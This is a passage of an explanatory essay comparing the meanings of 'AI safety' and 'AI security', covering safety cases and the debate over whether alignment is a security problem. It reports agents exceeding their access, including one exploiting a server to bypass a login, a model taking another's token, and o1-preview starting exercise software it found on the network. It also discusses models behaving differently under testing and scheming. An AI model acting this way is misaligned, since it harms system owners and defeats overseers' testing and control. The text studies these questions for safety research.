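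Whether the meaning of "safety" has crept depends on the starting point. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If so, its users may never have stretched an engineering term, and bias and misinformation were the later additions. It also seems odd to call human extinction a new kind of harm, since a machine that killed everyone would damage human health. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also covers cases where people might survive but lose their autonomy. Their evidence for creep consists of selected statements, and they do not count how often writers used each meaning each year.

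They think the wider meaning may lead people who assess a system to consider more kinds of harm, and how these interact. They also think developers who write a safety case may have to say which harms it covers, and for whom they have made the risk acceptable. This second benefit is still mostly a hope, because most of the existing literature on safety cases is about physical harm.

Using "safety" broadly causes quarrels within the field and may make the word too vague to use. After the 2023 summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti imagined the American workplace safety agency having to prevent discrimination as well as injuries. A vague term also helps companies with "safetywashing", or presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress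 on safety. Some researchers who work on safe and responsible AI also don't want to be associated with effective altruism.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

"AI security" is also ambiguous. People use it for at least three kinds of work, which protect different things:

- Protecting an AI system from manipulation. Attackers may poison its training data, use prompt injection or coax private information out of it. Here the engineer protects the system's behaviour and data.
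- Using AI to attack or defend computers. A model can search software for flaws, which its user may then repair or exploit. Defenders use the model to protect everyone else's software.
- Keeping model weights from rival states. The engineer protects a company's most valuable files. Officials may also want to preserve a national advantage or keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands.

Success at one of these doesn't bring success at the others. A company could guard its model weights well enough to stop any foreign intelligence service from copying them, and still sell a product that follows instructions hidden in a web page. A company that publishes its weights no longer has to keep them secret, but its users still need protection from hidden instructions.

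The remedies differ too. Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software with a patch, but if a model reveals private information, its owner may have to retrain it, change its instructions or accept some of the risk. A government that spends its whole "AI security" budget on rival states may therefore do nothing to protect a hospital whose email assistant follows instructions from strangers.

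Lin and colleagues' definition covers the first and third meanings, since they list both manipulation and model theft. It fits the second poorly, because there the AI system is a tool that attackers or defenders use, and the target may be an ordinary computer.

### Five cases

The table applies four definitions to five cases. Lin and colleagues sort by intent, Qi and colleagues mainly by what needs protection, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini by whether the work aims to reduce harm from AI. The last column uses Fearnley and Habli's safety-science baseline. Some entries are inferences because none of these researchers worked through all five cases.

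| Case | Intent | What needs protection | Any harm from AI | Safety science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool is biased against women | Safety: its makers didn't intend the bias | Safety: the tool harms people outside it | AI safety | Outside the baseline: a systemic injustice |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security: the system is the victim | AI safety, if the aim is to prevent later harm | Outside the baseline, unless the copy causes injury or damage |
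| A doctored road sign fools a self-driving car | Security, and a safety failure too if the car crashes | Security first, then safety | AI safety | Safety: people could be hurt |
| A model helps a user make a weapon | Security if the user tricked the model; unclear if the user simply asked | Safety, and also security if the user broke a guardrail | AI safety | Safety: people could be hurt |
| An agent breaks into a system nobody told it to attack | Safety, if only people's intentions count | Safety for the agent's developer, security for the owner of the other system | AI safety | Safety, if the break-in damages health, property or the environment |

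The definition by harm gives nearly the same answer every time, so it won't help a company decide which team should handle a problem, though it may help a conference decide which papers to accept. The other definitions do divide the work between teams, but they give different answers for the biased hiring tool. An engineer who follows the safety-science baseline could leave it to the ethics or legal department, while Lin and colleagues would give it to the safety team.

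The definition by intent doesn't settle who should handle the weapon case. Lin and colleagues define security as resistance to attacks on the AI system, and a user who asks a plain question and gets an answer hasn't attacked it. But they also count preventing deliberate misuse as security work, and they make avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" a safety task. A safety team and a security team could each use these statements to claim the problem or to leave it to the other.

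Intent is even less help in classifying the break-in. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent for a supplier's current prices, which are behind a login page. The agent exploits a flaw in the supplier's server and brings back the prices. The manager wanted only a price list, and the developer wanted an agent that finishes its tasks. If only their intentions count, this was an accident. But the agent chose steps that would bypass the login, and to the supplier it looks like an intruder.

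Lin and colleagues list only people and organisations as adversaries, such as criminals, states and malicious insiders. Even if they added software agents, the break-in would not fit their definition of AI security, because the agent attacked an ordinary server and not an AI system.

Small changes to the story would also move it from one category to the other. If the agent had read a page where a rival had hidden an instruction to break in, the case would count as security because a malicious person was involved. The supplier's logs might look the same, and the supplier would have to repair the same flaw. If the manager had instead told the agent to get the prices by any means necessary, the case might fall between accident and intent. Lawyers have categories such as recklessness for such conduct, but this definition has none.

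It may be more useful to ask whether the source of the danger adapts to the defences. Noise on a line doesn't change in response to a checksum, but an agent that keeps trying to finish its task may look for a second flaw once the supplier has repaired the first. The supplier would then be in something like the min-max game that Qi and colleagues describe, although nobody meant any harm. They classify rogue AI as a safety problem, but protecting people from it may require security methods.

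### How separate are the researchers?

Two research teams have measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are in practice, but neither did the same for AI safety and computer security.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers published by 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. They labelled authors the same way, by the terms in their papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together.

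They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side, more than chance would explain. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 89.7%. However, 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, so the two sides were not fully separate, though one term from the other list was enough to make a record mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also claim that very few people connect the two fields, but the evidence for this is weaker. They say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but their results are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from how co-authorship works in general, because a few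 prolific people are linked to many others.

The distance measurements are also mixed. In the network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the fuller version of *Mind the Gap!* reports that only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears.

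*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored the papers on how seriously they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used these scores to sort the papers into four groups.

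| Relation to the other field | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | The paper doesn't seriously discuss the other field | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | It places the two fields' concerns side by side | 72 |
| Critical bridging | It discusses the differences and looks for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | It rejects the other field's approach | 32 |

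Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, though both rates were below 2%. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

The figure of 95.4% probably makes the divide look more hostile than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper may also score low because its topic gives no reason to discuss the other field. A paper on how a robot explores a maze, for example, may not mention hiring bias because it isn't relevant. The scores are also uncertain, because the researchers' own ratings at first agreed only modestly with the model's. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

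The two fields share problems, such as explaining why models produce the outputs they do. Ethics researchers often want an explanation that a person can use to challenge or change a decision, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the model. The fields overlap most directly on human values. Normative and moral reasoning appeared in about 31% of bridging papers, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. Some bridging papers apply a training method from AI safety to the question of whose values a model should follow.

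This research barely covers security. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller counted "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" as safety terms, but told their language model to reject papers about traditional cybersecurity threats. The survey in *Studying People to Study AI* found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than others, but it did not include security among its four main research areas.

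The closest evidence comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack. None of the 59 bridging papers did, though about 12 would have at the same rate. Research on resisting attacks therefore seems to play little part in the conversation between AI safety and AI ethics. These researchers may work more closely with computer security specialists, but neither team set out to sample computer security papers.

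## Why do safety engineers object to how AI researchers use their terms?

AI researchers have borrowed terms from engineering, including "hazard", "safety case" and "red teaming". To an engineer, each refers to a specific piece of work. Safety engineers complain that AI researchers often use the terms without doing the work, so officials and customers may assume somebody has done it.

### From hazards to a safety case

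Suppose a carmaker wants to sell a car that brakes by itself when something is in the way. Its safety engineers would take roughly these steps:

1. Define the system and its use. The system consists of the sensors, the software, the brakes and the driver. The engineers also state the speeds, roads and weather in which it should work.
2. Identify the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind.
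3. Estimate the risk of each hazard, by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.
4. Set requirements that bring the risk down to a tolerable level. Engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they can't, they try to make it rarer or less harmful, for example by having two kinds of sensor agree before the car brakes at full force.
5. Verify that the system meets the requirements, through track tests, simulations, reviews of the software and studies of how drivers react.
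6. Argue in a safety case that the car is acceptably safe for the stated use, and show which evidence supports each claim.

The steps overlap because a test may reveal a new hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the safety case as a document that engineers start during development and keep revising until the product goes out of service. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965.

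Verification is harder for software than for mechanical parts. Engineers can measure how quickly a type of valve wears out by testing thousands of them. Software doesn't wear out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that it fails because of design mistakes, which only a change to the design can remove. Engineers therefore demand stricter development methods for more critical software, and rely on those methods where they have no measured failure rate. This approach works less well for machine learning, because a model's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns.

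### Why safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety analysis must cover people and organisations as well as machines. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, comes in the wrong situation, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they look for reasons why each of these problems might happen.

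In the carmaker's diagram, the software commands the brakes, the driver can override the software, managers decide how much testing to pay for, and a regulator can order a recall. A driver who trusts the automatic braking may watch the road less, a hazard that testing the software alone would not reveal.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) uses Leveson's work to criticise the *International AI Safety Report*. That report's glossary defines safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and its definition of a system leaves out the user. Dobbe thinks this confuses safety with reliability, which a single part can have. Pilots, for example, fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because they get newer measurements during the flight and have trained for sudden changes.

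Harm can also occur when every part is reliable. Dobbe's example is accurate face recognition used by someone who wants to marginalise a group, but that harm is deliberate. The braking car is a clearer example of an accident. It stops for a cardboard box, as its designers intended, and the lorry behind hits it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) makes a similar complaint about alignment research. It looks for real cases of three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In one case, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software did not identify her, and the operator who was supposed to supervise the car was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

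Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a lorry in Florida because it did not distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. The car gave no warning, and its automatic emergency brake did not activate. The driver could have taken over but did not. Alignment researchers study this ability to override a system under the name "safe interruptibility". The board listed over-reliance on automation among the causes and found that Tesla had no effective way to keep drivers engaged.

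In both cases a safeguard existed and people did not use it. Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety researchers concentrate on the developer's control over goals and training, and neglect ordinary engineering work such as specification, integration and maintenance. In another of their cases, which involved no crash, a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million on an advice system built on IBM's Watson. The system learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law barred the use of patient records. Its advice was often too general to help, and it could not keep up when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer.

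Raji and Dobbe chose these cases themselves, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also stated that it dealt with technical problems in machine learning. But it described reducing accident risk as what the public calls "AI safety", so a reader could easily conclude that AI safety consisted only of these technical problems.

### Khlaaf's objections

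In 2023, Khlaaf objected mainly to treating alignment as safety. To engineers, a requirement is a statement of what a system should do, so a developer who wants a model to follow human values has set a requirement. Safety engineers ask what harm could follow both if the system fails to meet its requirements and if it meets them.

An alignment researcher could answer that people want a system to harm nobody, so any harm shows that it was misaligned. Khlaaf argues that good intentions cannot replace a search for hazards, because a system that meets a well-meant specification may still do harm that nobody had looked for. In practice, a developer who equates safety with alignment may stop work once the model behaves as intended.

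Khlaaf also objects to calling the search for a model's harmful outputs "red teaming", because in computer security the term means testing whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack.

The criticism had a commercial side. Khlaaf published the paper through Trail of Bits, a security consultancy. A week later, the firm's *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced that it had set up a practice to assess AI risks with a mixture of safety and security methods, so the firm was offering a service to address the problem the paper described. But Khlaaf later moved to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and continued to make the same argument there, which is some evidence that the objection was more than marketing.

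The argument became more political at AI Now, where Khlaaf and West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025) accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". The paper was mainly concerned with military AI and who decides how much risk is acceptable. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr held that in a democracy, engineers should calculate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life.

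Engineers can turn such a limit into a target for each part of a system. On the scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce, a safety function at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten when needed. At the highest level, it may fail at most once in 10,000. The safety case then has to show that the system meets the target. Khlaaf and West complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework reversed this order by using a safety case to set the target.

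They also complain that AI researchers promise to avoid "catastrophe" without defining or quantifying it. This is partly unfair because, according to Feakins and colleagues, one of the papers that Khlaaf and West cite defines catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But that definition doesn't include a maximum acceptable probability for such an event.

Khlaaf and West fear that an official who has to approve a military system will see the words "safety case" and assume that it meets military standards. This is plausible, but they give no example of an official making this mistake.

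### Two schools of safety case

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York make the most detailed comparison. One of them, Habli, also co-wrote the study of how the meaning of "safety" has broadened. They distinguish an assurance school, which comes from the older industries, from an alignment school, which writes safety cases for the most capable AI models.

| | Assurance school | Alignment school, according to its critics |
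|---|---|---|
| When the case begins | During development, and it continues until the product goes out of service | Mostly at the decision to release a finished model |
| Why the system counts as safe | Its makers reduced the risks at every stage, and tests support this | Tests of the finished model found no unacceptable danger |
| What one case covers | The whole system | Sometimes a single stage, as in a "pretraining safety case" |
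| Relation to fixed rules | Each case suits its own system and changes with it | One proposal would turn arguments into hard standards |
| "Risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous | Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them | An influential paper recommends them alongside safety cases |
| Organisational culture | More important as the danger grows | One paper implies that it matters only for less capable systems |

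Passengers can trust an aircraft because its engineers reduced the risks throughout development. Successful test flights add to that trust but would not be enough on their own. Feakins and colleagues argue that a frontier AI developer should likewise explain its choice of training data and model design, as well as the finished model's test results.

They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in aviation and nuclear power. That comparison doesn't support using safety cases for AI if the researchers leave out those industries' methods.

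This is a good argument, though safety cases have a less certain record than it suggests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan is a standard source on "paper safety", the practice of producing a safety case as a formality.

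The two schools are also closer than they appear in the table. Buhl and colleagues tell developers to begin a safety case during development and update it after release, which is the assurance school's central demand. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the treatment too brief. However, the safety case is also a boundary object. An engineer may take its diagram of claims and evidence as a summary of years of design decisions, when its authors only meant to justify a release.

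### A brake and a language model

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give an example of an alignment-school safety case. Their template sets out what they call an inability argument, which is that a model is safe to release, as far as hacking is concerned, because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm.

The argument starts with a way of causing harm, such as an amateur using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. Testers then need tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as breaking into a practice system. If the model, or an amateur working with it, does no better than the apprentice, the developer concludes that the model doesn't make this kind of attack much more dangerous. Goemans and colleagues begin with the attacks that need the least skill because they assume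 that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The table compares this template with a simplified safety case for the automatic brake.

| | Automatic brake | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The car is acceptably safe at stated speeds, on stated roads and in stated weather | The model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack if released |
| Evidence | Hazard analysis, design records, failure rates of parts, track tests, studies of drivers | Expert opinion on likely attacks, scores on hacking exercises, trials with people, records of how the tests were run |
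| Standard to meet | A target failure rate or a level of rigour, usually from an industry standard | A comparison with a human apprentice, and a judgement about what is acceptable |
| How the case can fail | The engineers missed a hazard, people drive outside the stated conditions, or drivers trust the brake too much | The exercises don't resemble real attacks, the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability, or someone invents a new kind of attack |
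| After release | Engineers study crashes and near misses, and can recall the car | The developer watches for new attacks, but cannot recall a model whose weights it has published |

The template is weakest on novel attacks. It supports its claim about them with evidence that the developer will monitor for them and respond. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. This gap matters because the missing argument would have to explain why a plan to notice attacks later makes the risk acceptable on the day of release.

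The assumption about easy and hard attacks is also open to doubt. A model's abilities are often uneven, so it may fail a simple exercise and still succeed at a harder one.

Buhl and colleagues also expected inability arguments to stop holding as models improved. A developer would then have to argue that safeguards stop a dangerous model from doing harm, or that the model can do harm but reliably won't. In 2024 nobody had well-established methods for supporting either argument.

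### What the authors of frontier safety cases reply

Unlike a brake, which has one function, a single language model may write a poem, repair software and advise a patient. Its developer cannot know what the next user will ask. Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to assess every possible risk scenario separately, so a developer who followed the engineers' six steps literally could not complete the first.

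Khlaaf proposes stating the operating conditions for each application and assessing the risks under those conditions. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, and aviation regulators certify only particular designs. A hospital would therefore need separate assessments for a model that sorts emergency patients and a model that writes bills. Dobbe goes further, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggesting simpler, purpose-built systems for many critical uses.

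This answer suits a hospital, which can control how its staff use a model. It helps less against criminals, who will ignore the stated conditions. Buhl and colleagues accept that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of general release. One possible settlement is for each business to make the safety case for its own use, while the developer answers for dangers, such as help with weapons, that arise wherever the public can reach the model.

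Another difficulty is that nobody can measure the rate of an event that has never happened. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below this limit, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event. Nuclear engineers can't wait that long either, so they calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but a language model has no comparable parts. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard because giving a number would imply a rigour that nobody yet has.

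The engineers concede much of this. In 2023 Khlaaf wrote that nobody could quantify the novel failures of AI systems as engineers do for older technology, and Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments. Khlaaf and West still demand numerical thresholds, which is consistent with these concessions if a system whose risk nobody can measure should not be approved for critical uses. Buhl and colleagues accept a version of this rule. They presume that a system is unsafe until somebody makes a convincing case that it is safe, and say that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems before then.

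The engineers' method is also hard to apply to human extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that even if a model has only a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. They suggest applying the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm, so the principle would forbid release altogether unless someone put a finite value on the harm.

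Both schools are troubled most by the reply that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Engineers have seen something similar in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. But people had written that software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. A language model might learn such behaviour without anyone intending it, and Buhl and colleagues note that even developers don't understand their models well enough to check for it by examining their internals.

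Feakins and colleagues would treat deception as one more hazard and try to reduce it at every stage, starting with training. They cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing a different goal, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest the developer could accept the rest as residual risk. But those percentages come from tests, so a model that hides its behaviour from testers could make the remaining risk look smaller than it is.

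## Is alignment a kind of security problem?

Security engineers have long dealt with malicious software that checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine and, if so, does nothing suspicious. A language model that hid its behaviour from testers would pose much the same problem. Some alignment researchers think their whole field resembles computer security. Others think the comparison is misleading, because a model in training is not an enemy.

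### The security mindset

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card for the buyer to fill in with an address where the company could mail them. The friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address a customer wrote down.

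Schneier argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security specialists think about how somebody could make them fail. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure too. Another replied that engineers mostly consider accidental failures, such as a flood under a building.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, quoted the essay in a post called *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*. Yudkowsky developed the comparison in the MIRI talk *AI Alignment* (2016). He said aligning a very capable AI would be hard in the way that building a rocket is hard, because great stress breaks parts that work at low speed. It would also be like launching a space probe, because engineers may be unable to reach it when something goes wrong, and somewhat like cryptography, because an AI that went wrong might search for ways past its safeguards.

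MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is Yudkowsky's fullest treatment, written as a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. In its main example, a programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines an intruder reading a file of passwords, so he encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover every password, and an intruder might trick it into doing so. A better designer stores only a hash of each password, calculated in a way that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the two results. The design no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

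Yudkowsky calls the reasoning behind a system's security its "safety-story", and wants it to rest on as few assumptions as possible. He admits that the distinction between ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill is his own. A critic complains in *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* that this usage is not standard in computer security, where people get credit for a potential failure only when they can demonstrate it. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, are a counterexample, because they treat any bug that could crash the system as a security hole, even if nobody has shown how to exploit it.

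The dialogue is also boundary-work. It presents the deeper skill as rare and hard to teach, and Yudkowsky expected some readers to see this as "a status grab". MIRI looked for the skill in its recruits. According to *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment, MIRI asked new researchers to write a short program that would do something useful and non-trivial if it ran on an infinitely powerful computer. Those who didn't think they could do this were asked to write one that would destroy the world instead. Senior staff then argued about what the program would really do, and people proved their skill as hackers do, by finding the flaw in somebody's design.

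### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument has roughly three steps:

1. A system that searches hard for ways to achieve a goal will find the gaps between what the goal says and what its designers wanted, much as an attacker finds the gaps in a program.
2. Patching the known gaps will fail, because the search moves on to the gaps that remain, and a more capable system can find more of them.
3. Designers therefore need a positive argument for why the system is safe, and a list of the dangers they have blocked is not enough.

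Yudkowsky supports the first step with a calculation. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Nobody trying a billion random inputs a second would hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one by searching deliberately. Yudkowsky concludes that the danger comes from the search and doesn't require malice.

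He illustrates the second step with an AI whose goal is to make people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy. When it becomes better at planning, it suggests giving them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. A still more capable version looks for a way to make the brain produce its own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. By then it may also realise that the programmers would object, and behave well until they can no longer stop it.

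### How well do the steps hold up?

The search for gaps is easiest to show in designs with an exactly stated goal. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed that an AI should try to compress its observations into shorter descriptions, expecting this to motivate it to pursue science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would score far better by building a device that encrypts an endless string of ones and then reveals the key.

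Trained models have done something similar on a small scale. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave to its o1-preview model. When part of the exercise failed to start, the model searched the network, found the software that managed the exercise and used it to start the missing part.

But a trained model need not pursue its score in the way Schmidhuber's design would. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who published a long reply to Yudkowsky in 2023, compared training to water running downhill. Water tends towards the lowest point, but it doesn't dig lakes deeper to sink further. A commenter on Arbital also separated two claims that Yudkowsky tends to combine, calling it sensible to assume that a system built to maximise something may do so very well, but much more speculative to assume that training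 a model to do anything impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence.

Attacks on language models partly support the step about patching, because a defence against one jailbreak often leaves similar ones open. But people search for these jailbreaks, so the attacks are weak evidence of what a model would do by itself. Patching also works better in ordinary security than the argument suggests. Arbital's own page says that defenders can, with tremendous effort, force a government that wants someone's files to send a burglar instead of hacking in. Patching is hopeless only against an opponent who finds flaws much better than the defenders do, and Yudkowsky accepts that his predictions depend on how capable AI becomes.

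The call for a positive argument resembles the safety engineers' demand for a safety case. But the failure of patching doesn't show that anything better is available. Cryptographers can make a positive argument for their designs because they keep the designs simple. Arbital gives the example of the German Enigma machine, whose makers added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the machine more complicated but easier to break, because it could no longer encode any letter as itself. A neural network with billions of weights is far from simple, and nobody has yet found the equivalent of the hashed password.

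Searching for such an argument also has a drawback. An early critic, in an unsigned comment on Arbital, pointed out that some proposed safeguards might make AI a hundred times as expensive to run, so developers wouldn't use them. The critic preferred to find workable methods first and harden them later, and thought the first cryptographers would have been right to do the same. Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, supports the opposite view. Its security professional worries most about very new kinds of system, whose builders have no established good practice to look up.

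### Is there an opponent during training?

Pope's main objection was that training has no opponent. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will switch to the ones that work. But a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, doesn't adapt to defeat it.

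He agreed that users attack models after release, but said that ChatGPT was not trying to jailbreak itself. He also did not think that good values had to survive every attack. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, yet most people have decent values and try to avoid such situations. An AI that wanted to keep its values could likewise avoid or report attempts to corrupt them.

Pope also thought that machine learning was too strange for intuitions from other fields to be reliable. Engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a network, or double its size, and it still works. Few people would expect a rocket or an encryption scheme to work after similar changes.

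His last point was that security specialists can usually tell whether somebody has broken a system, while alignment researchers often can't agree on what a result means. One researcher built an artificial example in which a flaw in the training process reinforced itself. Another enlarged the example from 16 dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results. People still disagreed about what either version implied for real models. Willingness to change one's mind when results arrive may be a sign that a disagreement is technical, but researchers in this debate had trouble producing results clear enough to test that willingness.

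Some critics accepted that the training procedure is not an adversary but said that the AI it produces may be one. On this view, developers need the security mindset when they choose the training data and the score, because most choices would lead to the wrong goals. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary but denied that ordinary training usually creates one.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that a conflict can arise earlier. Suppose developers delete every document about a dangerous subject from the training data to keep the model ignorant of it. A good enough learner might work out the subject from what is missing. The developers would then want the model to learn less well, while the training process makes it learn better. The conflict is real, but it concerns what the model knows and doesn't show that the model wants anything harmful.

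A third reply is that 99% may be too low. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), even rare failures matter when a system operates at scale. A model that fails once in a million actions and takes ten million a day will fail about ten times a day. But Pope's figure was the chance that training produces an AI with good values, and such an AI might make many small mistakes without being dangerous. He also thought developers could improve on 99% by training several models and having them check one another. Even so, a 1% chance of creating a hostile and very capable AI would far exceed the risks that aviation or nuclear regulators accept.

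The agent behaviour reported in 2026 supports both sides. The Claude model that took someone else's access token got around an obstacle, as an intruder might. But it did so to finish its task, and in coding work it did such things less often when its instructions were better.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often training produces a system that works against its developers. Security engineers have no special knowledge of that, but their experience is more useful for defending against attacks by users, which Pope also regarded as a security problem, and for limiting the damage if an agent misbehaves for any reason.

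### What security specialists say about alignment

Some security writers regard talk of AI catastrophe as speculation. *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary by Tom Johansmeyer for the British defence think tank RUSI, compared it with the fear of "cyber war". Two analysts at the RAND research organisation announced in 1993 that cyber war was coming. Nearly 20 years later, the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that it had never happened and probably never would, but the fear persisted. Johansmeyer noted that warnings about AI often used words such as "could" and "may", and thought that fear of extinction distracted security staff from present threats.

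The comparison is a useful caution against basing policy on imagined disasters. But anyone who warns of a disaster in advance can only say that it could happen, and one false alarm is little evidence about the next. Johansmeyer also wrote before AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, so there is now more experience to draw on, though none of it involves anything close to extinction.

MIRI had already answered the charge of speculation with examples from security. Researchers successfully studied covert channels, which pass information through parts of a computer not meant for communication, decades before anyone saw one in real use. Cryptographers also prepare codes in advance to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

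Other specialists think established practice would prevent much of the harm. Schneier's blog post *On AI Security* (2026) describes how software security began with testing finished products from the outside, then turned to examining code and design, and finally developed standards for how companies build software. The post predicts that AI will follow a similar path and recommends good assurance processes in the meantime. It warns that no instrument will measure how secure an AI system is.

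*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) is more dismissive of alignment. It compares alignment to education, which reduces crime but can't eliminate it, and points out that no country protects nuclear warheads merely by educating the guards. It adds that nobody can distinguish an aligned model from one that pretends to be aligned, whereas a limit on permissions works regardless of what happens inside the model. This is a good reason to limit permissions, but it only weakly supports neglecting alignment, because governments also vet the people who guard warheads, and an agent can misuse the permissions it needs to be useful.

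Security specialists also know how often defences fail. Williams-King and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini, who is known for breaking the defences of machine-learning systems. Researchers spent years trying to protect image classifiers from pictures with tiny, invisible changes that cause wrong answers. They published about 9,000 papers and found no satisfactory long-term defence. Carlini thinks the researchers may have made the task too hard by letting attackers see the model's weights, but he also thinks language models may be even harder to secure.

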